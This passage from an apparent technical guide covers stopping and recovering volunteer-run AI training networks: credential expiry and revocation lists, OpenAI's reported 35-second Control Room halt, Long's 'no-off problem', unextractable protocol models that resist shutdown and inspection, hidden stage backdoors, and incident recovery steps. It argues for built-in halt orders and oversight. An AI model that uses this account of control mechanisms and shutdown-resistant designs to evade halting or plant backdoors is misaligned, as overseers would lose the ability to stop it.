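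The tests also showed that such a system is hard to stop by removing machines. When up to five contributors in a stage quit during an averaging round, the remaining machines still exchanged more than 90% of the data, and later rounds were stable. Halting the system requires either stopping nearly every host in at least one stage or having the operator withdraw a stage that only the operator runs.

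### How long a rejected peer stays connected

Suppose credentials last one hour. A peer renews at 12:00, and at 12:01 the operator decides to reject it. Its credential is valid until 13:00, so honest peers will accept it for another 59 minutes. If machines renew just before their credentials expire and the operator's decision comes at a random time, the average delay is 30 minutes. Software often renews earlier to survive short outages. If it renews every half hour, each machine's credential has between 30 and 60 minutes left at any time, and the average delay rises to 45 minutes.

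These figures assume that peers close a connection when the credential expires. Avraham and colleagues describe the check as happening when two machines connect. If a system checks only then, a rejected peer could keep an open connection for much longer than an hour. The software should therefore close each connection at the expiry time unless the other side presents a new credential.

An hour matters less for training than for the security of the hosts. Agora's run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, so an hour covers 612 million tokens, or 0.12% of the run's total, and one bad machine would handle only part of that. But an attacker who knows of a flaw in the other hosts' software may need only a few minutes to exploit it.

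Five-minute credentials would shorten the delay. Sixty machines would then make 720 renewals an hour, a small addition to the roughly 3,500 requests an hour that Agora's admission service already handled. But any outage of that service longer than five minutes would disconnect everyone.

A *revocation list*, a signed list of cancelled credentials, avoids this. If hosts download it every five minutes, they disconnect a rejected peer within about that time, while ordinary credentials can still last an hour. An attacker might block the download, so each list needs an expiry time, and a host that has had no valid list for, say, 15 minutes should close its connections. Anyone who can take the list's server offline could then stop the project for a while, but that is better than leaving hosts exposed.

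### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI can stop model output much faster on machines it controls. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to all research workloads that run models and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out this and other safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

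凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each time a job asks a model for more output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The software temporarily stores recent permissions, which accounts for the 35 seconds. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service is restored.

Deciding whether to stop the system can take much longer. OpenAI, for example, gives staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a problem after an urgent alert. The table adds those 30 minutes to the time each method takes, using example settings for a volunteer project.

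| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Including 30 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | 35 seconds | 30 minutes 35 seconds |
| Halt order, with hosts checking every minute | 1 minute | 31 minutes |
| Revocation list, downloaded every five minutes | 5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| One-hour credentials alone | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |

A volunteer project can therefore come close to OpenAI's speed on hosts that receive and obey the order. But it can't match OpenAI's coverage, because OpenAI controls both the machines and the software that refuses the requests.

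Volunteer projects could still copy the rule that a host stops when it hears nothing from the operator. The update program would let the workload run only while the host held a recent signed permit. If hostile peers cut a host off from the operator, a halt order would never reach it, but the host would still stop when its permit expired. The owner could remove the check, but few volunteers would have a reason to. Neither this check nor Control Room undoes what an agent has already started, so a host that runs agents must also end every program they started.

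### Designs that no one can switch off

Some developers want a network that no single party can stop. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research points out in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that a shared model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would all have to withdraw within a short time, and many will be reluctant to leave if the model earns them money. A model capable of influencing people might also persuade others to add machines. Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

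As an emergency measure, he suggests that outsiders could join a dangerous training run and deliberately send bad updates until it failed, accepting the financial loss. This would work only if the project's checks on updates were imperfect. If the checks were nearly perfect and took little compute, he writes, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. Better protection against saboteurs therefore makes a dangerous run harder to stop, which is a strong reason to build in a halt order from the start.

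*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that would make outside control harder still. Participants train and run a model together, but nobody can assemble a complete working copy, because the system regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages so that the changes cancel out.

Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The system doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5. Later it multiplies the first by 4 and divides the second by 4, giving 48 and 0.625. The product is 30 each time. But someone who copied the first stage between these two changes and the second stage after both would have 12 and 0.625, which multiply to 7.5. The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and discards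 each one after use.

In tests on a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker who had collected mismatched stages needed at least 60% as much computing power to repair them as to train the model from scratch. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed the model's responses by about 3%. The experiments were simulations on single machines, and the security depends on most participants being honest.

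The reasons for the design are mainly economic. Long argues that paid networks can supply enough computing power for the largest models, but unpaid volunteers can't. By his figures, Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as 350,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Paying contributors from the model's earnings works only if nobody can copy the model and offer it more cheaply from a data centre. Long also sees a safety benefit, since nobody could take the weights away and remove their safeguards.

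Long and colleagues themselves warn that these models "prevent the ability to inspect or disable model weights", which rules out some safety evaluations and content controls. They say the design could help people run harmful AI services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, and that the network continuously publish measurements for outsiders to check.

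These suggestions are sensible but inadequate. Monitoring can reveal a problem without giving anyone the means to stop it, and the participants who would enforce the rules may be earning money from the model. A participant who controls one stage can plant a backdoor without changing the public data or training methods, so making these public does not remove the risk of hidden poisoning, contrary to what Long argued in 2024. If nobody can assemble the weights, investigators also lose one way of looking for a backdoor.

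The design would also complicate recovery. Saved stages work together only if the network saved them between the same two changes, and keeping them all in one place would create the complete copy that the design is meant to prevent. A volunteer project should avoid this design unless the hosts' software also requires a regularly renewed permit to run. Agora's 2026 run was easier to stop because Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages.

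### The order of recovery

After a suspected compromise, the volunteer and the operator should work in this order:

1. **Disconnect.** The volunteer unplugs the network cable or turns off the Wi-Fi, and pauses the virtual machine if there is one. The operator issues a halt order with a short warning if other hosts may be affected.
2. **Preserve logs.** The volunteer copies the logs, the list of running programs and the list of automatic tasks to an empty USB drive, and keeps a snapshot of the paused virtual machine.
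3. **Revoke.** The volunteer reports the incident from another device. The operator cancels the machine's credential and any other key that the attacker could have read.
4. **Replace keys.** The operator creates new project keys on a computer that was never connected to the compromised one. The host's own new key has to wait until after step 5.
5. **Reinstall from verified software.** The volunteer downloads installers on a clean device, checks their signatures, erases the PC's disk and restores documents but not programs from the backup.
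6. **Change exposed passwords.** The volunteer starts with email, because other accounts use it for password resets, and signs out all existing sessions.
7. **Check other home devices.** These include the laptop, the backup drive, the printer and the router's settings.
8. **Restore the model.** The operator goes back to a copy saved before the corruption began.
9. **Tell volunteers.** The operator publishes a full account, including the affected versions and dates and what each volunteer should check.

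If a hostile program seems to be deleting or encrypting files, the volunteer should switch the PC off at once, even though this loses anything held only in memory. Otherwise, it is worth taking a few minutes to save evidence. In one of the fake BOINC infections, the installation script had deleted itself, but a Windows log still contained its text. Agora's directory entries expire when a machine leaves, so the operator must also save the monitoring program's history to know who was present.

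A volunteer who is sure the attack never left the virtual machine can delete that machine instead of erasing the PC, but erasing the PC is safer if there is any doubt. Someone with a clean phone or laptop should change important passwords immediately rather than wait for step 6. Access tokens count as passwords. Pluralis Research's setup program asks for a token for the contributor's Hugging Face account and saves the answers in a file, so an Agora volunteer should cancel that token. The volunteer should also remove the router's rule for Agora's port, normally 49200 for the first GPU.

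### Why new keys need a clean machine

If someone creates a new key on a compromised machine, the attacker can copy it immediately. When the operator then cancels the old key and readmits the machine, believing the problem is solved, the attacker holds a valid key that nobody suspects. The replacement may also have alerted the attacker that the operator is investigating.

In the fake BOINC infections, AsyncRAT, a remote-control program from the same campaign, had its own scheduled task, so it could have kept running after a volunteer removed BOINC. If the volunteer then changed passwords on the same PC, the attacker might have recorded every new one.

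The damage is much greater when the key signs software. If an operator creates a new code-signing key on a build machine that an intruder still controls, hosts will replace the old key with it, and the intruder can sign programs for all of them. The operator must then replace the key again and convince volunteers that the second replacement is genuine. Root keys kept offline make this possible, because hosts can use them to check the new key without trusting the compromised machine.

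### Restoring the model and restarting

Removing a malicious worker doesn't remove its effect on the model. Agora averages every weight once in 400 steps, so by then the worker's values have mixed into every other copy of its stage. The operator has to choose a checkpoint from before the first bad update, which may have come well before the first alert. All stages must go back to the same step, since each has adapted to the others.

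Going back three days in a run like Agora's would lose about 37.5 billion tokens of training, or 7.5% of the total. The operator should also withdraw the later saved copies, because new contributors load their starting weights from them. If nobody can tell when a backdoor entered the model, the only reliable choice may be to restart training from scratch.

Before restarting, the operator should discard jobs and changes that built up during the halt, since running them all at once could cause an outage like OpenAI's. Hosts can then return in small groups, starting with the operator's own machines. The operator should sign the message inviting volunteers back and tell them to use the download address they already know, because an impostor could send a similar message with a link to malicious software.
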